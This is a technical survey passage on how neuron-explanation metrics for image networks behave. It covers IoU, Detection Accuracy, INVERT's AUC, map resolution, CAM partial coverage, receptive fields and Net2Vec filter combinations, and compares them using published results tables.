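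The overlap score is the share of a concept's images in which the filter is active anywhere on the concept. If a dataset has 40 pictures of tennis courts and the filter is active somewhere on the court in 30 of them, the score is 0.75, no matter how much of each court the filter covers.

They compared single labels with three-term formulas for every filter in the last layer they examined in four networks.

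| Network | Filters | Formula has higher IoU | Formula has higher Detection Accuracy | Single label has higher Detection Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 99.8% | 43% | 56% |
| AlexNet | 256 | 100% | 61% | 38% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 99.95% | 45% | 54% |
| DenseNet-161 | 2,208 | 99.95% | 43% | 56% |

IoU is almost always higher for the formula, while Detection Accuracy is higher for it only about half the time. This makes sense because when two concepts never appear in the same image, as with most scene labels, the Detection Accuracy of "A OR B" is the average of the scores for A and B, weighted by their number of images. The joint score therefore can't exceed the higher of the two. For example, given equal numbers of bullrings and tennis courts, a filter that finds 80% of the bullrings and 50% of the tennis courts scores 0.65 on the two together.

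Detection Accuracy removes the advantage of long labels but gives one to short labels. When Makinwa and colleagues used it to pick the explanation from the ten best candidates at each step, 438 of the 512 filters in ResNet-18 got one-word labels. Under this rule, "bullring" would beat "sports ground" whenever the filter detected bullrings slightly more reliably than sports grounds in general, even if most of its activity was on tennis courts.

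Makinwa and colleagues had more success using Detection Accuracy only to decide when to stop adding terms. With this rule, 245 filters kept a single label. The team judged by hand that 179 of those labels summed up the longer formula the ordinary search would have returned. They also found that Detection Accuracy correlates better than IoU with the network's accuracy on the images concerned. The correlation was weaker for explanations picked with Detection Accuracy itself, so the measure isn't a good target for the search.

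The measure's main weakness is that it doesn't penalize activity outside the label. It resembles a detector's recall, the share of true cases found, so a mask that is active everywhere gets a perfect 1 for every concept. The measure also favors large concepts, because a filter is more likely to overlap them by chance. A filter that is active at three random places in an image has a 14% chance of touching an object that fills 5% of the image, and an 88% chance of touching one that fills half. It will always touch a scene label, because the label covers the whole image.

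Detection Accuracy nearly removes the cap on scores for widespread concepts. In AlexNet's conv5, a filter has about 53,000 active positions across Broden's 63,305 images. A colour appears in 59,250 of them on average, so a filter with each active position in a different one of those images could reach a Detection Accuracy of about 0.9, while its IoU couldn't exceed 0.055. La Rosa and colleagues later used the same name for a version that counts pixels, dividing the shared area by the area of the label. That version brings the cap back, because a filter active on 0.5% of the pixels can't cover more than 2.5% of a concept that takes up a fifth of them.

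### Testing the measures themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures for bias towards labels that are too narrow or too general. In their first example, a unit is active on the dogs and cats in a set of six pictures, but not on the bear, monkey or flamingo. "Animal" is true of every picture that activates the unit, so it gets full marks, the same as "pet", on a measure based only on those pictures. "Dog" gets full marks on a measure based only on the pictures where the concept is present, because the unit is active on every dog. IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

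The two tests generalise this example. In one, Oikarinen and colleagues take the right concept for a unit and delete a random half of its labels, which makes it too narrow. In the other, they add random labels until the concept has twice as many, which makes it too general. A sound measure should give a lower score each time. A measure passed if its score fell by at least 0.001 for more than 90% of units in both tests. It had to do this for real units from vision and language models and for simulated units that match a concept perfectly. The table shows the results for real units.

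| Measure | Score falls when half the labels go | Score falls when labels double | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| Share of active inputs that show the concept | 98.7% | 0% | fails |
| Share of the concept's inputs that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
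| AUC, with activation used to detect the concept | 52.8% | 99.99% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |

The F1 score, which always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU, also passed. So did cosine similarity, but it can give very poor results when the same constant is added to all of a unit's activations, even though the next layer could easily cancel out the constant.

The measure in the fourth row is the one behind most human evaluations, including the one of Network Dissection's labels, so those evaluations can't reveal that a label is too general. The measure in the fifth row is a close relative of Detection Accuracy, and it shares the tendency to favour narrow labels. (Oikarinen and colleagues call the fourth "recall" and the fifth "precision", because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. Papers that treat the unit as a detector swap the two names.)

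Random labels might be a poor stand-in for real categories, so Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced each of 1,000 image classes with the next more general category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. IoU fell for 99.8% of the matching output units. This is good evidence that IoU doesn't simply favour the more general answer when it is used to decide whether a particular unit responds to dogs or to animals in general.

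But that evidence concerns units that match a concept strongly. For weak matches, Oikarinen and colleagues' algebra gives the same inequality as for OR terms. Random extra labels raise IoU when the ratio of active to inactive pixels outside the concept is higher than the current score. At a 0.5% threshold, this happens only for scores of about 0.005 or less. At a loose threshold, it can happen at scores that seem to show a reasonable match.

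Both tests also change the label of one fixed unit. Neither checks whether a score of 0.3 means the same for sky as for a leg, and the constant mask shows that it doesn't.

How a score treats broad concepts matters more when the search has more concepts to choose from. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a method that searches coarse and fine vocabularies together and automatically selects the level that aligns best with each unit. Any bias in the alignment measure toward broad or narrow concepts then distorts how general the network appears.

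### Ranking images with AUC

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, a method that scores units by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. INVERT reduces each activation map to one number per image, usually the average, and needs only labels for whole images. The AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept produces a higher number than a random image without it. A unit whose activation is unrelated to the concept scores about 0.5 however common the concept is, whether it is a rare breed of dog or sky. There is also a standard significance test for whether a score differs from 0.5 only by chance, which the small IoU scores of Network Dissection lack.

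INVERT did well on units whose meaning is known in advance. It found the correct class for 73% to 87% of the output units in three image classifiers, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. The comparison is unfair to Network Dissection because an output unit produces one number per image, so there is no map to compare with a mask. On two segmentation networks, which do produce maps, the methods were close, with 98.8% against 95.1% on one and 95.2% each on the other.

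AUC favours narrow concepts. Bykov and colleagues used 50,000 images from ImageNet, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. If 500 images outside a class activate a unit more strongly than all 50 images in it, the AUC is still 0.99, because those 500 are only 1% of the images outside the class. Yet only 50 of the top 550 images belong to the class. Deleting half the class's labels would barely change the score, which is why this use of AUC fails Oikarinen and colleagues' first test.

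Bykov and colleagues saw the effect in their own results. When they searched without restrictions, the best explanation was typically a single class, so they let the user set a minimum and maximum fraction of images that a label may cover. The labels for one ResNet-18 unit changed as follows.

| Minimum fraction | Best label with three terms | Images covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
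| 0.5% | recreational vehicle OR truck, but not pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| 1% | public transport OR motor vehicle, but not car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

They call this a trade-off between simplicity and precision. The AUC alone can't show whether the unit responds to large vehicles or to three kinds of truck, because the answer depends on a minimum the user chooses.

The maximum can be no higher than 0.5, so a label can't cover more than half the images. That excludes the average Broden colour, which appears in 94% of images. INVERT also treats an image with a small patch of sky the same as one that is nearly all sky. However, averaging the map favours large objects, because they can activate a filter in more places.

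### Comparing sky with a leg

For methods that can mark as much of an image as they like, the constant mask offers a simple correction. The gain over it, as a fraction of the gain that was possible, is

(IoU − p) / (1 − p)

Suppose sky covers 40% of the evaluated pixels and scores 0.50, while legs cover 3% and score 0.30. Sky has the higher raw score, but its gain is 0.17, compared with 0.28 for legs, so the layer does more to locate legs than sky.

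This correction would be wrong for a filter limited to 0.5% of the pixels. For a concept that covers 20% of the pixels, even a perfect filter with this limit reaches an IoU of only 0.025, so its gain would be negative. Such a filter's IoU should be compared with the highest IoU the limit allows for each concept.

Correlation can avoid this problem because it is zero for any mask unrelated to the concept, however large. But if the map has already been cut down to 0.5% of the pixels, correlation cannot exceed 0.71 for a concept that covers 1% of the pixels, or 0.14 for one that covers 20%. It works better on the original activations. In Oikarinen and colleagues' trial on units with known concepts, most of them output units, correlation on those activations separated right explanations from wrong ones better than any other measure tested.

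| Measure | Bias with respect to breadth | Comparison between narrow and broad concepts that holds up |
|---|---|---|
| IoU, fixed tight threshold | Caps widespread concepts | Each score as a fraction of its own ceiling |
| IoU, marked area free to grow | Adds credit for pixel share | Gain over the constant mask |
| Detection Accuracy | Favours large concepts and short labels | How reliably one filter finds concepts of similar size |
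| Correlation, original activations | No credit for unrelated overlap | Narrow and general labels for the same unit |
| AUC, as in INVERT | Favours rare concepts | Labels that cover a similar fraction of images |

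## Map resolution, receptive fields and partial coverage of large objects

Thresholds and overlap scores both use an activation map, which in deep layers is a coarse grid. For simple geometric reasons, a coarse grid mainly lowers the scores of small concepts, so it does little to explain the low scores of broad ones.

### What a coarse grid costs

A network that shrinks a 224 by 224 pixel image to a 7 by 7 map keeps one value per filter for each cell of 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose a concept fills a square with sides of s pixels, and the concept map is a square of the right size that sits d pixels too far to one side. The two squares share (s − d) × s pixels and together cover (s + d) × s, so

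IoU = (s − d) / (s + d)

as long as d is no larger than s. The table shows the effect of an error of half a cell, which is 16 pixels on a 7 by 7 map and 8 pixels on a 14 by 14 map.

| Side of the square | Share of the image | IoU on a 7 by 7 map | IoU on a 14 by 14 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.5% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 32 pixels | 2% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 160 pixels | 51% | 0.82 | 0.90 |

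The map's cells are also too large for very small objects. An object that fills 1% of the image covers about 500 pixels, half the area of one cell on the 7 by 7 map. If the map marks one whole cell, the IoU can't exceed 0.49. If the object sits where four cells meet and all four are active, the IoU is 0.12. Interpolation can trim the marked region a little, but it can't recover the object's outline from such a coarse grid.

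The accuracy lost to a coarse map depends on the size of a concept's pieces, not their total area. If sky shows between tree trunks, with trunks and gaps each 32 pixels wide, it fills half the picture, but a sideways error of half a cell again reduces the IoU to 0.33. Coarse maps can therefore lower the IoU of a widespread concept that appears in small pieces, such as black. Open sky above a field should lose very little.

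### Comparing layers of different resolution

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared the best single filter for each concept with a weighted sum of all the filters in a layer. The weighted sum did at least as well for 91.6% of concepts in AlexNet's first layer, but for only 75.7% in conv5. The exceptions were either concepts with very few training images, mostly between 10 and 100, or very small objects that filled less than 1% of an image on average. Fong and Vedaldi found training unstable for these small objects, particularly in later layers with low resolution. They also identified the size-weighted loss function as a cause, and Schwalbe's later gains from changing the training settings suggest that it was partly responsible.

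Fong and Vedaldi also found that GoogLeNet's layer inception5b, with 7 by 7 maps, located concepts less well than VGG-16's last convolutional layer, with 14 by 14 maps. GoogLeNet's 14 by 14 layer, inception4e, did better than VGG-16's. They attribute inception5b's weak result to its low resolution, which is plausible, but inception4e also comes earlier in the network, so its filters may differ in other ways.

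Finer maps don't always help. *Background Activation Suppression for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) describes BAS, a method that trains a small generator to outline an object using only image labels. The generator was attached to three layers of VGG-16 and tested on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. A prediction counted as correct if the box around the predicted region had an IoU above 0.5 with the true box.

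| Map size | Birds located correctly |
|---|---|
| 56 by 56 | 83.4% |
| 28 by 28 | 91.1% |
| 14 by 14 | 85.4% |

The finest map followed the edges of birds better but picked up more background, because it comes from an earlier layer that separates birds from their surroundings less well. Even the 14 by 14 map was enough to draw boxes around most birds.

As expected, higher resolution helps object detectors, which learn from labelled boxes, more with small objects than with large ones. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) reports that, in tests on diseased grape plants, higher resolution significantly improved detection of objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. For large objects, average precision went from 0.587 to 0.581, a difference well within chance variation.

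Map resolution also doesn't explain why AlexNet's best sky score in MIT's lists is lower at conv5 than at conv3, since both layers have 13 by 13 maps.

### Marking the head and missing the dog

A filter can respond to only one distinctive part of a large object. If a dog's head makes up a quarter of the dog's area in an image, a filter that marks exactly the head has an IoU of 0.25 for "dog", regardless of the map's resolution. Lowering the threshold helps only if the filter responds more strongly to the rest of the dog than to the background.

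Fong and Vedaldi show a likely example of partial coverage in AlexNet's conv5 layer. Filter 66 appears to respond to the torsos of farm animals, and its best matches include sheep, horses and cows. Even if a filter detected torsos perfectly, its map would miss each cow's head and legs.

Research on weakly supervised localisation, which tries to find objects using networks trained only on image labels such as "sparrow", has measured this kind of error on thousands of images. The standard tool is the class activation map, or CAM. Many classifiers end by averaging each filter's map to one number, then computing a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. A CAM applies one class's weights to the maps themselves and adds them up, which preserves the positions. The method then thresholds the CAM and draws a box around the region above the threshold.

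The averaging step does little to favour full coverage during training. On a 7 by 7 map, a filter that outputs 49 in one cell and zero elsewhere has the same average as one that outputs 1 in every cell. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Information Bottleneck for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, also trace partial coverage to the final layer, which passes on only some of the task-relevant information. If a bird's head is enough to identify its species, a classifier gains little from the wings. *Online Refinement of Low-level Feature Based Activation Map* (2021) shows an example in which the CAM marks only a bird's head.

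*TS-CAM* (2021) counts how often this happens. It sorts wrong boxes into several types, including boxes that lie mostly inside the object but cover too little of it and boxes that contain most of the object but are far too large. The percentages below are shares of all test images.

| Method | Dataset | Box covers only part | Box far too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, VGG-16 | CUB | 21.9% | 10.5% |
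| CAM, InceptionV3 | CUB | 23.1% | 5.5% |
| TS-CAM | CUB | 6.3% | 2.9% |
| CAM, VGG-16 | ImageNet | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| CAM, InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| TS-CAM | ImageNet | 3.8% | 7.7% |

Partial coverage is common for the birds in CUB and rare for ImageNet's more varied classes, probably because of the training task. Every CUB picture shows a bird, so the network has to rely on details that differ between species, whereas many ImageNet classes differ across the whole object. TS-CAM produces fewer boxes that cover only part of the bird by using a transformer, a type of network in which each image patch can use information from every other patch from the first layer on.

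Poor thresholds cause some of the apparent shortfall. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) compared plain CAM with five newer methods under a common protocol and found no significant improvement over it. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024), plain CAM on a ResNet50 located 70.4% of CUB's birds when the evaluation used true boxes to choose the threshold. The BAS paper lists only 57.4% for the same type of network. But under the 2024 protocol, TS-CAM reached 90.2% on CUB. It led plain CAM by about 20 points there and by less than three points on ImageNet, where partial boxes are rare.

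CUB also has outlines of the birds, so maps can be compared with them pixel by pixel. With VGG-16, CAM's highest IoU at any threshold was 0.46, and BAS reached 0.62. A better threshold alone therefore can't make CAM match BAS.

Other maps cover too much of the image. *MinMaxCAM* (2021) reports that CAMs from VGG often mark only the most distinctive region, while those from other networks sometimes cover the whole image. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) found that, on one set of chest X-rays, CAM predicted areas 3.56 times the size of the target. A region that large can't score above 1/3.56, or 0.28, even if it contains the entire target.

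The BAS paper reports that localisation is worse for small objects, especially on ImageNet, but this doesn't show that the maps cover large objects well. Its largest size group contains objects whose boxes fill at least 80% of the image. A box around the whole image would have an IoU of at least 0.8 with each of these boxes, so it would always count as correct.

All this evidence concerns objects, mostly birds. Sky doesn't have distinct parts such as a head, but a filter could still respond mainly to clouds or to the edge of a roof against the sky. If conv5 filters are more specialised in this way than conv3 filters, that would explain the drop in sky's score, but we can't confirm it from MIT's lists.

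### Near and distant people

Large objects might also score badly if a network represented the same thing differently at different sizes. For example, weights fitted mostly to distant legs would miss close ones. Schwalbe tested this on AlexNet and VGG-16, both trained to classify ImageNet pictures, and on Mask R-CNN, a larger network trained to detect objects.

The five concepts were leg, arm, foot, hand and eye. The images came from MS COCO, where annotators have marked the joints and eyes of many of the people shown. Schwalbe drew lines between the marked points for legs and arms and placed dots for the other parts, then estimated each person's height in pixels from the distances between the points. This worked for about 46% of the annotations. The experiment used three size groups.

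| Group | Person's height relative to the image |
|---|---|
| Far | 20% to 38% |
| Middle | 38% to 71% |
| Close | 71% to 133% |

A person can be taller than the image if the image cuts off part of the body. Each body part had more than 10,000 training examples and 300 test examples in every group.

For each part and layer, Schwalbe fitted a concept vector with one weight per filter. The weighted sum used a 1 by 1 kernel, so the prediction at each position depended only on the filter values there. Schwalbe first fitted one version to people of all sizes and tested it on each size group. As already mentioned, the results showed no differences beyond IoU's heavier penalty on small objects.

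A single vector for all sizes might still be a compromise that suits no size well, so for AlexNet and VGG-16 Schwalbe also fitted separate vectors to each group. Some of these specialised vectors did worse than the general vector, even on the group they were fitted to, whereas they should have done better if near and distant legs had different representations. In the best layers, each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the general vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The vectors for distant people deviated most. No weighted combination of the specialised vectors had a similarity above 0.95 with the general one, so fitting to a single size seems to lose some information.

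Schwalbe then tried larger kernels, which combine the values at neighbouring positions, and sized them according to the body part. For a leg, the kernel measured 0.3 by 0.1 times the person's height. Larger kernels improved some scores but rarely changed which layer was best, and Schwalbe concluded that they weren't necessary.

The experiment is good evidence that these networks represent a leg in much the same way at different distances, but weaker evidence about concepts that fill the picture. Schwalbe marked legs with lines only 2.5% as wide as the person was tall, or about 6 pixels for a person who fills the height of a 224-pixel image. If the leg is half the person's height, its mask covers just over 1% of the image. Even the "close" legs were therefore small compared with a sky.

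### Where a deep location gets its information

A 1 by 1 kernel can work well on a deep map because each position already combines information from a wide area of the image. In AlexNet, the receptive field is 99 pixels wide in conv3 and 163 in conv5, where it covers about half the area of a 227-pixel image. In deeper networks it can be larger than the image. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) gives a width of 435 pixels for the last layer examined in ResNet50. With a 224-pixel input, a position near one corner can depend on pixels almost at the opposite corner.

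A filter can therefore be active over a bird's wing because of features of the bird's head. Each value on the enlarged map sits at the centre of its receptive field, but the information that produced it may have come from anywhere in that field. A good IoU is evidence that the response lines up with the concept, but not that the concept's pixels caused it.

A concept bottleneck model scores concepts such as "curved beak", then predicts the species from those scores. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much outside information can enter these scores. The researchers trained several versions of the model with 112 bird concepts, froze the concept scores, and fitted a linear classifier to predict the species from the scores alone. The more species information the scores contain, the more accurate this classifier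 is.

They compared a ResNet50 with three BagNets, which resemble it but limit each position to a small square of pixels.

| Network | Receptive field | Species accuracy from concept scores | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | most or all of the image | 72% | 95.8% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 by 33 pixels | 43% | 90.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 by 17 pixels | 32% | 84.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 by 9 pixels | 16% | 76.2% |

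Classifiers that used human annotations of the concepts in each image reached at most 37.5%. The ResNet50 scores therefore carry much more information about the species than the annotations do, and most of that extra information disappears when each position is limited to a small patch. Saralajew and colleagues caution that swapping networks may change more than the receptive field, and that the annotations are noisy because only one person labelled each image.

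High concept accuracy can be a warning sign here. Training used the same concept labels for every picture of a species, and those labels match the annotations of individual pictures only about 82% of the time. A model that predicted only what each picture shows would score about 82%, so ResNet50's 95.8% must depend partly on recognising the species.

Small receptive fields also lowered concept accuracy, to 76.2%, because a tiny patch can't capture concepts such as shapes, patterns and combinations of colours. The same would apply to many large concepts. For example, a 9-pixel patch of blue could be sky, water or a painted wall. A network needs a wide receptive field to tell them apart, but a wide field makes it harder to identify which pixels produced the answer.

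BagNet-33 makes that easier, because each score comes from one known patch. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay near the right part of the bird, at a distance of no more than 15% of the bounding box's diagonal. With species-wide labels, the patch was close enough for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model was using the head to predict what the body looked like. With labels for individual pictures, the figures were 59% and 46%, although tails and legs stayed below 10%. The receptive field was the same in both cases, so the head's dominance came largely from the labels.

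The team also blurred parts of the bird. In the BagNet-33 model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on average. Blurring another part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by only 0.135. The team repeated the test on a concept embedding model, which stores a vector for each concept alongside its score. Blurring the relevant part lowered that model's score by just 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

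### Discovered regions grow with depth

Kowal and colleagues extracted concepts without labels and found large regions in deep layers, which suggests that these layers do not respond only to small distinctive parts. Their method starts at the deepest chosen layer and groups the positions in each image by the similarity of their activations across all filters. It then divides each region further at each earlier chosen layer in turn. Finally, it clusters the regions from many images to obtain each layer's concepts. The table gives the average region size as a share of the image for two convolutional networks and two transformers.

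| Layer examined | ResNet50 | VGG-16 | MViT | ViT-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.2% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| Second | 11.9% | 6.8% | 15.2% | 24.4% |
| Third | 23.9% | 15.5% | 28.1% | 35.8% |
| Fourth | 47.9% | 46.8% | 50.1% | 54.1% |

Kowal and colleagues say that this growth is expected by design. The method makes each earlier region by dividing a later one, so the earlier regions could hardly have been larger. Splitting every image in two would also give final figures near 50%, and the deepest layers did tend to yield about two concepts per class, typically the object and its background.

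The sizes are therefore weak evidence that networks learn larger concepts with depth. But the split between object and background suggests that deep activations can distinguish large regions when the method compares positions across all filters, even if a single filter would mark only the head.

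## Concepts encoded by several filters together

A filter that marks only a dog's head gives a poor map of the dog, but a second filter may respond to legs and a third to fur, and the three together could outline the animal fairly well. If networks encode concepts this way, low scores for single filters are not evidence that the layer lacks the concept.

### Fewer filters than concepts

Fong and Vedaldi note that the AlexNet they studied has 256 filters in conv5, while Broden has 682 concepts with outlined regions. If each filter stood for one concept, at least 426 concepts would have no filter. A layer that encodes more concepts than it has filters must therefore encode some of them with combinations of filters.

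The argument depends on how many concepts the network needs. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet probably has little need to represent "wall socket", but it has to distinguish 1,000 classes, which is already about four times the number of filters in conv5.

Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 filters, replaced its fully connected layers with an average of each filter's map, and trained the network on places. Many more concepts gained a detector, while accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Some concepts may have lacked a detector before because conv5 had too few filters, although the change to the final layers could also have contributed to the increase. Widening conv5 to 1,024 and 2,048 filters hardly raised the number of detected concepts further. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that detecting more may not help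 it recognise scenes.

Superposition is a stronger version of the counting argument. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines it as a layer of n dimensions linearly representing many more than n features. A layer could spread 256 concepts over 256 filters and still keep their directions at right angles to each other, so a weighted sum could read out any one concept without interference. A filter that responds to several concepts is therefore not proof of superposition, a distinction *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also draws. With 682 concepts, however, some directions have to overlap.

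Neuroscientists have had a similar debate about whether individual neurons in the brain respond to one thing or to a mixture. The "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites evidence for both kinds of neuron.

### How Net2Vec works

Net2Vec learns a concept vector, with one weight per filter, for each concept. It starts with Network Dissection's thresholds, then discards the strength of the activations and keeps only whether each filter is active. At every location it adds up the weights of the active filters:

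s = Σ w_k · [a_k > T_k]

The bracket is 1 if filter k's activation is above its threshold and 0 otherwise. A sigmoid function turns s into a number between 0 and 1. The concept map contains every pixel where this number is above one half, or equivalently, where s is positive.

Weights can be negative, so a combination of filters can isolate something that no single filter does. Suppose one filter outputs 1 on both dogs and cats, and another outputs 1 only on cats. With weights of 1 and −2, the weighted sum is 1 on dogs and −1 on cats, so the map contains only dogs.

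Training adjusts the weights until the map resembles the concept mask. Most concepts fill a small part of the image, so if every wrong pixel counted equally, a map that marked nothing would score well. Fong and Vedaldi therefore weight the errors by the concept's average size. If a concept fills 5% of an image on average, its own pixels get a weight of 0.95 and all other pixels 0.05. Missing one concept pixel then adds as much to the total error as wrongly marking 19 pixels outside the concept.

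To minimise this balanced loss, a method should mark every pixel where the concept's probability is above its average, which is 5% in this example. For small concepts, this produces large, loose maps with a poor IoU, which probably contributed to the low scores for object parts.

Fong and Vedaldi fit the weights on training images and calculate the pooled IoU on separate validation images. They use only images that contain the concept, so a dog filter's score does not drop if the filter is also active in images without dogs. For example, *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* reports that 26 images activate the best single filter for "train" more strongly than any picture of a train. The same rule applies to single filters and combinations, so their scores can be compared with each other, but not with those of Network Dissection.

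Net2Vec also includes a classification task, which only requires deciding whether an image contains the concept. For this task, Net2Vec averages each filter's original activation map, without a threshold, and learns one weight per filter plus a constant. Half the test images contain the concept, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The task needs no outlines, so it can include scenes and textures, for a total of 1,189 concepts.

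Fong and Vedaldi test how many filters it takes to encode a concept by first fitting a weight for every filter in the layer. They then keep only the F filters with the largest absolute weights and fit new weights for those.

### How much combinations improve the scores

The table shows the percentage of concepts for which the learned weights did at least as well as the best single filter.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
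|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Combinations of filters perform up to four times better than single filters for colours, and the supplement reports IoU gains of up to 0.4 for individual concepts. Combinations improve segmentation less often in deeper layers, partly because of the training problems with small objects on coarse maps.

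Fong and Vedaldi also calculated a separate IoU for each image. For "dog" and "train", the best single filter scored zero on many images containing the concept, often because no activation passed the threshold. This is partly unavoidable, since a conv5 filter averages less than one active location per image, and active locations tend to cluster. The pooled IoU counts the missed area but doesn't show how many images have no detection.

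Looking only at the images that activate a filter most strongly also hides this failure. Fong and Vedaldi instead ranked the images with a non-zero score and picked one at every tenth of the range. For dogs and aeroplanes, the learned weights produced sensible maps for most of these images, even those ranked near the bottom, while the single filters did so only for images near the top.

Combinations of filters still outperform single filters in the classification results, which don't involve the threshold. But this comparison may exaggerate their lead, because the single filter was the one with the largest weight in the full classifier, which isn't necessarily the filter that works best alone. For six of the concepts, including cats and dogs, the chosen conv1 filter classified only 44% to 49% of images correctly, which is worse than chance.

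A classifier can also use context. In the classification task, the concept vector for "wheel" has a cosine similarity of 0.51 with that for "road". A road makes a wheel more likely, so a filter for roads can improve accuracy without encoding any part of a wheel. Context helps less in segmentation, because the map has to show where the wheel is.

### What the activation threshold contributes

The segmentation sum has no constant term, so it is zero at any location where no filter is active, and the map can't include that location. If each of F filters is active on 0.5% of locations, the map can therefore cover at most F × 0.5% of them, and it reaches that limit only if no two filters are active at the same location.

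Fong and Vedaldi found that segmentation performance in conv5 peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The table compares these numbers with the coverage that an average label in Broden would need, assuming all images are the same size.

| Category | Pixel share of an average label | Filters needed if each were perfect | Filters at the peak | Most they could cover |
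|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part | at most 1.3% | up to 3 | 8 | 4% |
| Object | at most 0.8% | up to 2 | 16 | 8% |
| Material | at most 2.7% | up to 6 | 8 | 4% |
| Colour | 9.1% | 19 | 128 | 64% |

For parts, objects and materials, the pixel share is an upper limit, because a label can't cover more of the dataset than the images it appears in.

Coverage explains why colours need so many filters. A single filter can't score above 0.055 for an average colour, while 8 filters could reach 0.44 and 19 could reach 1. Real filters overlap and mark pixels of other colours, so the number of filters needed in practice is much higher.

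The fourfold gain for colours is therefore weak evidence of distributed coding. A single filter could encode blue completely by responding more strongly to every blue pixel than to any other pixel. The threshold would still leave it active on only 0.5% of locations, so it would score 0.055 if blue covers as many pixels as the average colour. Adding three filters that are active on other blue pixels would raise the score fourfold, to 0.22, even though the first filter already contained all the information.

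Coverage can't explain where the other categories peak. An average material covers more of Broden than an average object does, yet materials peak at 8 filters and objects at 16. Two perfect filters would be enough to cover an average object, so the other fourteen must help in some other way. They may respond to different parts or varieties of the object, or help to exclude things that resemble it.

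The cap is also much looser for rare concepts. The supplement lists a conv5 filter that scores 0.47 for "polka-dotted". Texture labels cover the whole image, so the filter must mark about 47% of the area of the polka-dotted images, even though it is active on only 0.5% of locations overall.

The bound is looser for pixels because the threshold is applied before enlargement. Interpolation then surrounds each active grid location with values that fall gradually to zero. Every positive value counts, so a lone active location can mark up to four times the area of its grid cell. The increase is smaller where active locations are next to each other.

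Schwalbe removed the threshold from Net2Vec and found no effect on test performance for five body parts. This result doesn't show whether the threshold's cap on coverage matters for single filters, because the comparison didn't include them. It tested combinations, and a full layer of 256 filters can cover the whole image even with the threshold. A better test would give each single filter its best threshold for the concept, then measure how much a combination adds.

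The filter counts at the peaks are also approximate. Fong and Vedaldi doubled F at each step up to 128, so a peak at 16 could lie anywhere between 8 and 32. They think results for parts and materials fell beyond 8 filters because training became less stable. If so, 8 would be a limit of the fitting procedure rather than the number of filters that encode the concept.

Concepts within a category also differ in how their scores change with F. Scores for aeroplanes and sofas kept improving as F grew, scores for birds and cows peaked early and then fell, and scores for bottles and chairs were highest with one filter. Despite this variation, F = 16 became a standard setting. For example, *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) includes "Net2Vec-16" as a baseline, alongside full Net2Vec and Network Dissection.

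### Filters shared between concepts

A single filter may also serve several concepts. Fong and Vedaldi counted how many concepts each filter was the best one for. In the segmentation task, about 15% of conv1 filters were the best for at least 20 concepts each. Some sharing is inevitable because conv1 has only 64 filters for 682 concepts, and every concept has a best filter even if that filter is a bad one. Filter 19 is the best for 25 concepts, but it scores above 0.04 on only seven of them, and its lowest scores, for "wave" and "base", round to zero.

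Filter 37, also in conv1, shows both this sharing and the effect of the cap. It is the best match for leaves, fields, grass, hedges and other vegetation, so it probably responds to green. It reaches 0.19 for "leaves" but only 0.04 for "green" itself, roughly as expected if green covers a large part of the dataset and the filter can mark only a small part of it.

The evidence from conv5 is better. The supplement lists 13 filters that score above 0.15 for several concepts on both training and validation images. They include these examples:

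| Filter | Concepts with validation IoU |
|---|---|
| 176 | sheep 0.20, dog 0.19, cat 0.17 |
| 32 | swimming pool 0.31, aquarium 0.26, pool table 0.26 |
| 55 | tunnel 0.21, washer 0.18 |
| 248 | labyrinth 0.28, swirly 0.18, bicycle 0.18, steering wheel 0.15, paisley 0.15 |

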